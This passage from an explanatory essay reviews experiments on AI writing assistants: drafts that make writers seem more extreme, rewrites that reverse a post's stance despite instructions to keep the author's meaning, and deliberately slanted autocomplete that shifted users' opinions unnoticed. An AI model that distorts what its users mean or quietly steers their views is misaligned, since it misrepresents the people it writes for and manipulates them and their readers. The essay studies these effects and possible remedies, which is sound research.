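In that study, 669 new writers followed the same procedure, but most had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the versions. One warning said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Another described AI's positive effects on clarity and relevance, and a third described all four effects. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own. Without a warning, people edited it 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time.

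Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the writers' choices. Their result does make it unlikely that the writers hadn't heard that AI can do this. But a writer who knows about the tendency still has to work out whether it affected the paragraph on the screen, by imagining how a stranger would read it. In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, nine people caught none of the swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, though some may have worked it out only then. Röttger's study could also have missed a change of a few percentage points, because each warning went to fewer than 200 writers.

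The third study tried changing the AI assistant rather than what writers do. It used only bullet points as input, because the effect on extremity had been largest with them, and each of its 769 writers tried three versions of the assistant. With the ordinary version, writers seemed 7.4 points more extreme than in their own paragraphs. For another version, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt, which explained that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and told the model not to distort the writer's stance. With that version, the effect was 6.2 points. The difference between the two versions could be chance (p = 0.08), and even if it is real, most of the distortion remained.

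Newer models may be better at following an instruction to keep the user's meaning, but they do not follow it fully. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models improve old Twitter posts on contested topics, with a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. They used classifiers to score whether each post was for or against its topic. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers scored as in favour. The more recent GPT-5.6 Luna did this to 19% of them, and under 1% of its rewrites went from in favour to against.

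Some of these reversals may be mistakes by the classifiers, which rely on embeddings and classified 82% of the original feminism posts correctly. The embeddings of polished prose might resemble those of posts in favour. But the published examples include clear reversals. One person mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A small model from Mistral turned this into a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice, with the hashtag #ClimateAction.

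Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded rewrites that reversed the author's opinion from their main analysis, because few people would post them. They still found that models shifted opinions in a consistent direction, towards support on most topics but against atheism. In one post, the author joked that people kept asking them about a future as a vicar, and that it was scary to think it might happen. In a model's version, which someone in a hurry might well approve, the author is half-convinced that this is destiny and asks for prayers.

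This pull towards one side differs from the effect that Röttger and colleagues measured, which was how far opinions seemed to be from the middle in either direction. A pull towards one side moves some opinions away from the middle and others towards it, so it would largely cancel out in their average.

### Choosing the draft closest to the writer's position

The remaining version of the assistant in the third study produced several drafts and picked one. To build it, the researchers used the ratings from the first study to train two *reward models*, programs that score text by predicting human judgments. One took a paragraph and predicted what stance readers would see in it, from 0 to 100. The other took a writer's bullet points and predicted what stance readers would see in the paragraph that person would write alone. The second prediction is necessary because people who ask for a draft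 usually haven't written their own version to compare it with.

When a writer submitted bullet points, the AI produced ten candidate paragraphs. The first reward model scored each of them, and the second supplied a target. For every candidate the system then calculated

δ = |candidate − 50| − |target − 50|

which is positive if the candidate seems further from the neutral midpoint than the writer's own paragraph would. It multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if the candidate was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme. The writer received the candidate with the lowest result.

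Suppose the target is 70 and three of the candidates score 84, 77 and 62. Their values of δ are 14, 7 and −8, and the weighted results are 9.6, 4.8 and 3.6. The system picks the paragraph that scored 62, even though the one that scored 77 is slightly closer to the target. The result also doesn't depend on which side a paragraph takes. A candidate that scored 30 would get a perfect result of zero even though it argued the opposite side, but a model that works from the writer's own reasons should rarely produce one.

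This method cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a 54.6% reduction when calculated from unrounded figures. However, the reward model that set the target was off by an average of 9.3 points on new examples, more than the distortion it was meant to correct. Errors like these partly cancel out over many writers, but any one writer could still receive a paragraph far from their position.

Writers preferred the selected AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for the ordinary version. The selected paragraphs also showed smaller gains than the ordinary assistant's in qualities people want from an AI draft: 27.3% smaller for apparent confidence, 26.9% for clarity, and 16.7% for apparent knowledge. Several unwelcome changes were also smaller.

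These attributes moved together because readers' impressions are correlated. When two ratings have a correlation of r, texts rated one standard deviation lower on the first are, on average, r standard deviations lower on the second. Perceived extremity had a correlation of 0.60 with confidence, 0.52 with clarity and 0.28 with knowledge. A system that picks less extreme drafts will therefore tend to pick less confident and less clear ones, even if no one asked for that. Across all the untargeted attributes, side effects were larger where the correlation was stronger (r = 0.72).

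Röttger and colleagues suspect that this trade-off will be hard to escape, and that developers will have little incentive to build assistants that people like less. They seem right about the incentive, but the difficulty of escaping the trade-off is less certain. A correlation of 0.52 means extremity accounts for only about 27% of the variation in clarity, so some drafts should be clear without being extreme. A system that scored both qualities might find them, but the researchers selected on stance alone. Part of the drop in approval may also come from the unusual prompt that produced the ten drafts, which was not used for the ordinary version. Showing some writers a random pick from the same ten would have settled whether it did.

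### What it does to readers

The last two studies, from June 2026, tested whether the changed impressions affect how readers treat a writer or what they think about the issue. In the fourth study, 802 readers each saw a paragraph, received 20p, and decided how much to pass to its author. They believed the author would receive three times that amount and could return any part of it, so passing on more money showed more trust. In fact, the researchers paid everyone a fixed return. Readers passed on 1.56p more for AI paragraphs than for human ones. Both sets of paragraphs came from the same people, so the extra trust had no basis in any difference between the authors.

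In the fifth study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the writers' own versions did.

Both advantages came mainly from the paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions most. For those, the trust advantage was 2.49p and the persuasion advantage was 2.87 points. Where AI had changed impressions little, the trust advantage was 0.58p and there was no detectable difference in persuasion. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that the effects come specifically from distortion. Another explanation is that AI changes weak paragraphs more than strong ones, so the pairs with the most distortion would also be those where AI had more room to improve the writing. Under either explanation, readers responded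 more favourably to the writers than they would have after reading the writers' own words.

Small effects on readers could add up if many people use the same assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with a standard model of how opinions spread, in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions their contacts express. In their version, an AI edits everything that people express. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, everyone is equally influential, and people give 30% of the weight to their original view. Suppose also that the AI moves each expressed opinion a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit then takes the average from 0.5 to 0.55. In the long run, the average opinion x has to satisfy

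x = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.9x + 0.1)

which gives about 0.59. The population ends up moving almost twice as far as one edit would take it, because each round of edits starts from opinions that earlier rounds have already shifted. Real people don't run every post through an AI or take every post at face value, so this is an illustration of the mechanism and not a forecast. It also needs a bias towards one side. An assistant that makes everyone sound more extreme would push the two sides apart instead.

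### Whether approval shows that the opinion is the writer's own

There is a good case that the writers' approval shows the AI served their intent. They had already finished their own paragraphs, so choosing the AI version saved them no work, and they were free to change any word of it. In 1,477 of the 2,835 cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. Politicians routinely approve speeches written by other people, and people still treat the opinions in those speeches as the politicians' own.

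But those 1,477 cases are only a third of all the comparisons. In the rest, writers preferred the AI paragraph for another reason, preferred their own, or had no preference. Writers also approve a paragraph as a whole. A writer who picks the AI version because it is clearer also accepts its extremity, but the choice doesn't show that they wanted it. They could have edited the extremity out, but only if they noticed it.

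In a more direct test, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. If people hold stronger opinions than they manage to express, and AI brings those opinions out, the impressions should have become more accurate. Some writers surely think they are more moderate than they are, but this is still the best evidence in the project that some of what they approved was not what they meant.

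Older experiments show how readily people approve political opinions that are not their own. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. Researchers asked people in two cities how far they agreed with twelve policies that divided the left from the right. While 113 of them filled in the form, the experimenter secretly completed another one that favoured the opposite side, then stuck it over their answers by sleight of hand. When asked to explain the altered answers, participants corrected only 22% of them and defended many of the rest. About 92% accepted a total score that put them in the wrong political camp. Those who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, corrected no more answers than anyone else.

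The participants' voting intentions also moved towards the false score, by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 2 points in a control group. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) did not replicate this shift in Argentina. They repeated the trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires with the help of trained magicians. Participants caught 40% of the alterations, and none of those who had a candidate changed their vote. In an online version that about 3,100 people completed, participants let 55% of the altered answers stand. About 5% of them changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

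Online participants also reported less confidence in altered answers, even when they did not ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues interpret this as unconscious detection. However, the program always replaced an answer with a mild one on the opposite side, and people may be less confident in mild answers in general.

Nobody deceived the writers in the AI studies, and they could take their time, so they were probably better judges of their text than people in a street experiment. But the Swedish and Argentine results both show that people can read an opinion, give reasons for it, and let it stand without ever having held it. The results conflict on how easily political views can be overwritten this way. A person's choice of candidate may be much firmer than their position on a single policy, which seems easy to overwrite and is the kind of opinion at stake in an AI paragraph about one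 policy.

Writers might be more careful when the stakes are higher. Participants were writing about assigned topics for a research study, and although most said they knew and cared something about the topics, none would have to defend the paragraph to a neighbour or an employer. But higher stakes do not always make people careful enough. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who regretted sending AI-drafted messages to partners, former partners or relatives. The researchers searched for such cases in a very large set of conversations, so these examples do not show how often people send an important message without enough care.

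The five studies also cover only British participants, short political paragraphs and models from mid-2025. Sounding cheerful and confident may hurt a writer less in a cover letter, or more in a culture that values restraint. Readers may judge a text differently if they know AI was involved.

Approval in these experiments shows that a writer was willing to use the text. To check whether the text also matches what the writer thinks, a writing tool could first ask writers to rate their agreement, as the first study did. Using a reward model like those in the third study, it could then show a writer who had put their agreement at 70 that readers of the draft would probably put it at 85, which is much more specific than a general warning. The reward model that scored paragraphs was off by about six points on average, so the tool would catch only the larger shifts, and no one has yet tested whether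 writers would act on this information.

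## Suggestions shown while a writer is still composing

The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues finished a paragraph of their own before they approved an AI version, so they had something to compare it with. Many writing tools make suggestions earlier. Autocomplete in an email program or word processor offers the rest of a sentence before the writer has a draft to compare it with, when their intent may still be forming.

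A suggestion seen early can influence what a person then thinks, writes or chooses, an effect called *anchoring*. In writing, the anchor is a phrase or an idea, though the usual examples involve numbers. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* mentions judging the price of a car, where people's judgments move towards information they saw beforehand. Visual designers call a similar problem fixation.

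Suppose the bakery's owner types "We are closing on Mondays because" and stops to think. The main reason is that the old oven needs a day of maintenance. The software offers "we want to spend more time with our families", which is also true and sounds warm, so the owner accepts it. The newsletter contains no false statement, but it gives customers a reason the owner had not meant to give.

### Judging a sentence before having an idea

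In Linda Flower and John Hayes's model of writing, a writer searches memory for an idea, puts it into words, writes it down and evaluates the result. Writers go back and forth between these steps, but they normally have something of their own before they evaluate it. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reactive Writers* that inline suggestions put evaluation first, because the writer has to decide whether to agree with a suggested sentence before working out what to say.

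The researchers recruited 19 people in the US and UK to write about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. When a participant paused for about two seconds, the assistant showed a possible continuation in grey at the cursor. Each participant then watched a replay of their session, and the interviewer stopped it at key moments to ask what they had been thinking. The replay helps people remember, although they may still invent reasons, as many did in Wu's experiment with swapped answers.

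The assistant ran on GPT-3, a model several generations old, and the researchers prompted it to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. They made it so opinionated in order to make any influence easier to see, and they acknowledge that the persuasive effects may depend on that choice.

Participants said that suggestions distracted them from their own thoughts. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said a trained writer, who started typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. Most participants were more welcoming and had low standards for accepting text. One called suggestions "more like a default". Some accepted whatever did not contradict them, and some liked the phrasing so much that they credited the assistant with expertise.

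After accepting a suggestion, people personalized it by adding examples from their lives or changing words such as "however" to "but". They usually kept its main idea. One participant was unsure whether the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from the claim that social media is, overall, good for society. That edit made the claim more accurate, but the participant was still correcting the AI's sentence rather than starting from their own thought.

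Suggestions sometimes influenced even the people who rejected them. Two participants disagreed with the assistant's suggestions and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still determined their topic. Others became less careful as they came to trust the assistant. One read every suggestion in full for the first four sentences, then began accepting them with the tab key without reading to the end.

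Participants could feel in control through nearly all of this. One had drifted from an "original neutral stance" but was comfortable with that because they could always have taken the text back. Another denied being influenced because they had turned some suggestions down. Bhat and colleagues argue that participants could refuse any idea but could not choose which ideas they saw.

### What people wrote about

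To see how common this was, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment with nearly the same set-up, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). People wrote with an opinionated assistant in 829 sessions and without one in 462. The researchers used language models to sort the essays and suggestions into 20 topics, such as loneliness, news and learning, or contact with friends and family.

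Much of the assistant's choice of topics carried over into the essays. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Sentences on this topic that participants typed themselves made up 7.5%, so the assistant's influence seems to extend beyond the words they accepted.

Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds of that topic appearing in the essay 3.97 times as high. A topic that would otherwise appear in 10% of essays would then appear in about 31%. For text that people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 10% to about 15%.

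These ratios probably overstate what the suggestions caused. The assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed, so someone already writing about addiction was more likely to see suggestions about it. The analysis also does not separate words typed before a suggestion from words typed after it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not strictly establish causation. The differences between groups are stronger evidence that the suggestions had an effect. Each group's essays leaned towards the topics its assistant favoured, and Jakesch and colleagues had assigned people to the assistants at random.

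The logs also suggest that people put effort into judging the suggestions. On average, they took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers estimated, from the pauses of people writing alone, that suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds if nobody had stopped to read them. That leaves around 40 seconds for evaluating the assistant's text.

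### Whether opinions change as well

The original experiment by Jakesch and colleagues examined both people's essays and whether their opinions had changed. They assigned 1,506 people in the US to write with no assistant, an assistant that favoured social media, or one that criticised it. A hidden instruction placed before the participant's text told the model which side to take. In early trials, the model still followed writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

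Without that extra push, the model's suggestions tended to match the writer's position when it was clear. Ordinary autocomplete may work the same way. If so, it probably has more influence on people who haven't yet taken a position.

Judges who read the essays sentence by sentence found that writers who used an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it probably compares odds. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good, and doubling the odds would raise that to about 44%. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small effects.

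Haste explains some of the change in the essays. The slant was strongest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but those who took four to six minutes still showed about half as much. Only 10% of people who shared the assistant's view and 30% of those who disagreed with it noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have made participants stick to it. A newer study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, did ask for opinions beforehand. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments.

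In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not fully explain the shift, and seeing them while writing seems to matter too.

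About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. This group probably included more people who disagreed with the suggestions, which should have made a shift towards the assistant's view harder to detect.

In the other experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 made the suggestions. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The views of people who saw such suggestions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. Around three-quarters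 of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but according to Dolan, neither message reduced the shift. Röttger and colleagues found a similar result with pop-up warnings about finished paragraphs. This may be because people who are warned learn that the suggestions lean one way but still don't see the missing arguments. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work only if they appear alongside the suggestions.

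It is also unclear how long the shift lasts or what causes it. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, they may infer their opinion from their own text, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily for a while. The last explanation best fits the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish between the three.

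All these assistants were instructed to take a side, and most commercial autocomplete presumably is not. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that deliberately built-in bias is now "a very plausible scenario". Even an assistant without such bias has to suggest some examples and arguments and leave others out. If it has no consistent slant, its effects on opinion may largely cancel out across many users, but individual writers still end up with points they had not planned to make.

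### Finding an opinion or having it replaced

One could object that none of this is a problem, because writers often find out what they think by writing, and editors, friends and books have always helped. An essay that departs from its author's first plan may be better for it. One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. An intention formed halfway through a piece of work is still the writer's own, and a tool that held people to their first thoughts would serve them badly.

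In the experiments, people randomly assigned to assistants on opposite sides moved in opposite directions, and most did not think the assistant had influenced them. If the assistant had only helped people discover what they already believed, its side should have mattered little. The experiments therefore provide a partial answer, which is that for at least some people, the conclusion depended on which assistant they happened to get.

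A persuasive human editor might have had the same effect, but none of the studies included one for comparison. Jakesch and colleagues point to research in which human co-writers changed each other's opinions gradually, whereas their assistant affected essays from the first sentence. This is weak evidence that the assistant's influence was of a special kind, because it could make suggestions seconds after the writer began, which few editors can do. The practical differences seem more important. Editors usually see a draft after the writer has had some ideas, and the writer can ask for their reasons and often knows their views. Millions of people may also use the same autocomplete, whereas their editors would differ.

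Suggestions can be one-sided even if the writer agrees with every sentence, so checking for agreement is not enough. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is both good and bad, so many people could probably have agreed with either assistant much of the time.

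A better way to tell help from substitution is to look at what happened to the ideas the writer would have had without the suggestions. A writer who has been helped still has those ideas or can explain why they dropped them, whereas with substitution the writer never considers them. One participant who shared the assistant's negative view said they "probably would've given a different reason" for it. Another noticed their thoughts shifting from the advantages to the disadvantages.

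Researchers could test whether an assistant displaces writers' own ideas by asking people to list their main points before it appears. At the end, they could show each writer the points missing from the final text, along with suggestions from an assistant arguing the opposite position. Writers who still keep the AI's argument can reasonably call it their own. If they restore several of their original points, the tool had probably led them to drop those points. The session logs can't be used for this test because they don't record what people planned to write. According to Science News, Naaman turns to AI in his own writing only after noting down his thoughts.

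### Comments, reasons and suggestions on request

Changing the interface might protect the writer's intent better than a warning would. Three recent studies tested such changes, but their results are easy to misread because a change can make writers feel more like the author without making the text more their own.

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared two interfaces, a chat window and comments attached to particular passages. Twenty-two university students used both in Microsoft Word to revise sample essays from a college admissions test. Some tasks focused on grammar, word choice and style, and others on argument and structure.

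For grammar and style, students changed 6.8% of the document with comments and 22.5% with chat. They pasted an average of 35 words at a time with comments and 199 with chat. One student who had used the chat "just copy-pasted the whole revised essay". This result is useful for writers who want light corrections but get extensive rewrites from AI. For argument and structure, the two interfaces did not differ detectably in how much of the document changed.

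Students also agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision when they used comments (4.0 against 2.3, apparently out of 5). They answered this question once per interface, after both kinds of task, so we can't tell whether they felt this only about the grammar edits, where they had kept more of the text, or about the structural edits too. Students also found using comments more mentally demanding, with ratings rising from 52 to 81 out of 100.

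The length of the feedback, rather than its position, may explain the difference. A typical comment was 29 words and a typical chat reply about 300, so the chat gave students much more text to paste. The students were also revising other people's essays, and they may guard their own writing more carefully whatever the interface. Lou and colleagues conclude that the revisions were of comparable quality, but they report no measurement of quality.

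*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether having to give a reason makes people more selective. Students in a data science course had up to 20 minutes to draft a research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for each draft. Four were sound, and the researchers had designed each of the other four to contain a different flaw: a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

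Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and 64 also had to write a brief reason each time. Having to give reasons cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions was 81% without reasons and 86% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. So the requirement didn't simply make students more suspicious of every suggestion.

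Making students decide on each suggestion separately did not have this effect. About 31% of them accepted all eight, almost the same as the 32% in a further group that could accept the whole list at once. Even students who wrote reasons often explained little. Some wrote only "stronger evidence" or "worth adding", and a common reason for rejecting the invented theory was that it did not support the student's argument. Only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned that it might be false.

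Giving reasons also takes time. Among students who did not simply accept everything, the median time spent deciding was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Half the suggestions in the study were flawed, far more than people would normally meet. If one in ten were flawed and the other figures stayed the same, a writer would have to give reasons for about 42 decisions, taking some 15 extra minutes, to avoid accepting one bad suggestion. That might be worthwhile for a thesis but hardly for an email.

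The study measured whether students accepted good advice but did not assess their revised drafts. Good advice can still change a proposal in ways its author did not want. The students also received the suggestions after finishing a draft, so the results are weak evidence about suggestions that appear mid-sentence, where requiring written reasons would interrupt the writer's thinking even more.

*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) studied people while they were composing, but its software showed suggestions only when the writer asked for them. The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", the same model in the role of a writing coach. Each suggestion was at most one sentence long and stayed grey until the writer accepted it.

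Participants felt less ownership of the proposal and cover letter than of the email, by 1.03 and 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, although they found them easier to write. Some of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, because participants always wrote the email without AI and the other two with it. A proposal for an imaginary product might feel less personal than an email even if the writer had composed every word.

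For half the participants, chosen at random, the software also imitated the style of a writing sample they had supplied. These people felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others, but their finished texts contained about five percentage points more AI text. Imitating writers' style seems to help them feel that the text is theirs, but it may also make them less likely to question a suggestion that sounds like something they would say. Supplying the sample could itself have increased the feeling of ownership, since only that half had to do it.

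Zhang and colleagues draw five design patterns from their work: wait for the writer to ask, keep suggestions short, match the writer's voice, present the AI as a coach, and mark AI text clearly until the writer accepts it. The experiment isolated the effect of only one pattern, matching the writer's voice. The coach appeared only with the cover letter, so its effect can't be separated from that of the task, and the other three patterns were the same in all the AI-assisted writing.

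Of these patterns, waiting for the writer to ask affects the order of composing most directly, because it leaves time to have an idea before reading someone else's. Bhat and colleagues similarly recommend saving inline completions for moments when the writer's direction is clear and moving suggestions that could change the topic or stance to a sidebar. Even when writers had to ask for suggestions, AI text made up about 30% of their proposals and cover letters, close to the 31% in sessions where suggestions appeared automatically, though the tasks and models were different. But the share of AI text doesn't show whose ideas the writing expresses. If the bakery's owner has already decided to tell customers about the oven and then asks for a good way to phrase it, the software may supply most of the sentence while the reason remains the owner's.

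## Story ideas and creative work across many users

If the same software gives many people similar ideas, their work can become more alike without any of them noticing. A bakery owner who accepts a suggested sentence can compare it with what they meant to say, but cannot see what thousands of other owners accepted that morning. Researchers have measured this homogenization mostly in short stories and lists of ideas, and they generally find that AI narrows the range of what a group produces. They cannot tell from similarity scores alone whether any one person ended up with something they did not want.

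### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned 95 people to write alone, 100 to have the option of requesting one story idea from GPT-4, and 98 to have the option of requesting up to five. The software sent GPT-4 the same request for every writer with the same topic, so the three-sentence ideas could not reflect anything the writer wanted beyond the topic. About 88% of those who could request an idea did so.

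Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher for writers who could request one idea and 8.1% higher for those who could request five, or about 0.2 and 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. Ratings of usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story was, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ detectably between the groups.

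To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding and averaged the embeddings of all the other stories in the same group. Each story's score was the cosine between its embedding and that average, multiplied by 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Among people who wrote alone, the least and most typical stories were 8.1 points apart, so the increases were about a tenth of that range.

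Comparing a story with the average of many stories gives higher similarity scores than comparing stories in pairs. Suppose every pair of stories in a large group has a cosine of s, and each embedding has length 1. Averaging the embeddings cancels much of what is unique to each story and leaves a vector of length about √s. The cosine between this average and another story is then about s/√s, or √s. Stories with a cosine of 0.64 in pairs would therefore have a cosine of about 0.80 with the average, so scores from studies that use different methods are not directly comparable.

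The extra similarity seems to come from writers anchoring on the AI's ideas. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% closer to the first AI idea the writer received than unassisted stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. Novelty ratings can rise even as stories become more alike, because each reader saw only six stories, two on each topic, and could still be surprised by a twist that GPT-4 had suggested to many writers.

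*Echoes in AI* (2025) describes earlier research in which each person's ideas were as varied with AI as without it, but ideas across the group were less varied. The writers could not have noticed this from their own ideas alone.

### How large the effect is and whether it lasts

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant tendency for work made with AI to be more alike, which publication bias did not explain. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece made with AI would be more typical of its group than one made without AI about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

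Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer suggest that people rely more on predictable suggestions when a task demands a specific solution. But a narrow task may also leave less room for differences in the first place, so a shared suggestion could have more influence on the result.

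Some of the studies gave people a new creative task after they had stopped using AI, and the similarity in their work seemed to persist. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary because it rests on few studies. If the effect is real, unassisted work may be a less reliable record of a person's intent, since someone who has used AI for months may have picked up habits from it. The analysis also found slightly less variety among essays and artworks published after AI tools became common. That evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment because other things changed over the same years.

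### Different models, similar answers

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) tested whether writers could avoid the problem by using different models. According to the 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, the researchers gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, one of which was to list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork. For the main comparison, they kept only one model from each of seven developers, so that near-identical models from the same family could not skew the result.

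The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but much more similar to one another. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between two models' answers was 0.459, compared with 0.738 between two people's, where 0 means the embeddings point the same way. Models tended to use the same words, which explains part of the gap. When the researchers kept only one-word answers to rule out similar phrasing, the gap narrowed but remained (0.708 against 0.850).

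Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found the same pattern in answers to real chatbot requests. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a page about success and wealth, and models from different companies used many of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case.

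These scores are less alarming than they sound, because much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above that level among all pairs of answers to the same request, even with a setting meant to increase variety, so some convergence is left to explain.

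When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither this study nor the one by Jiang and colleagues shows how often people would choose the river today. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not use the answers from their small human pilot as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett did compare the models with people, which makes their evidence more convincing, although listing uses for a fork is very different from writing a story.

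### Asking for several different candidates

Tuning a model on raters' preferences favours typical answers, so one remedy is to ask for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling*, the source of the repeated coffee joke, proposes also asking for a probability with each answer. The probabilities may not be what helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% for a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities, though the probabilities slightly helped a small Llama model.

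Asking models to be original also makes their answers more varied, though still less varied than people's. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and promised them $200 for the top score, the average distance between answers rose from 0.459 to 0.576. They call the improvement slight, but it closed about 42% of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and generic also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from changing the usual instructions in any way. Making the models' word choices more random added variety too but soon produced gibberish, according to *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026).

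More varied embeddings do not necessarily mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, this more than tripled the variety of the embeddings. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

Another approach is to vary the model's role. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's design with 300 plots generated by ten AI personas, and concluded that varied personas can reduce the tendency of AI help to make stories more alike. It had only 32 or 33 stories per group, about a third as many as the original, so it was less likely to detect a small rise in similarity.

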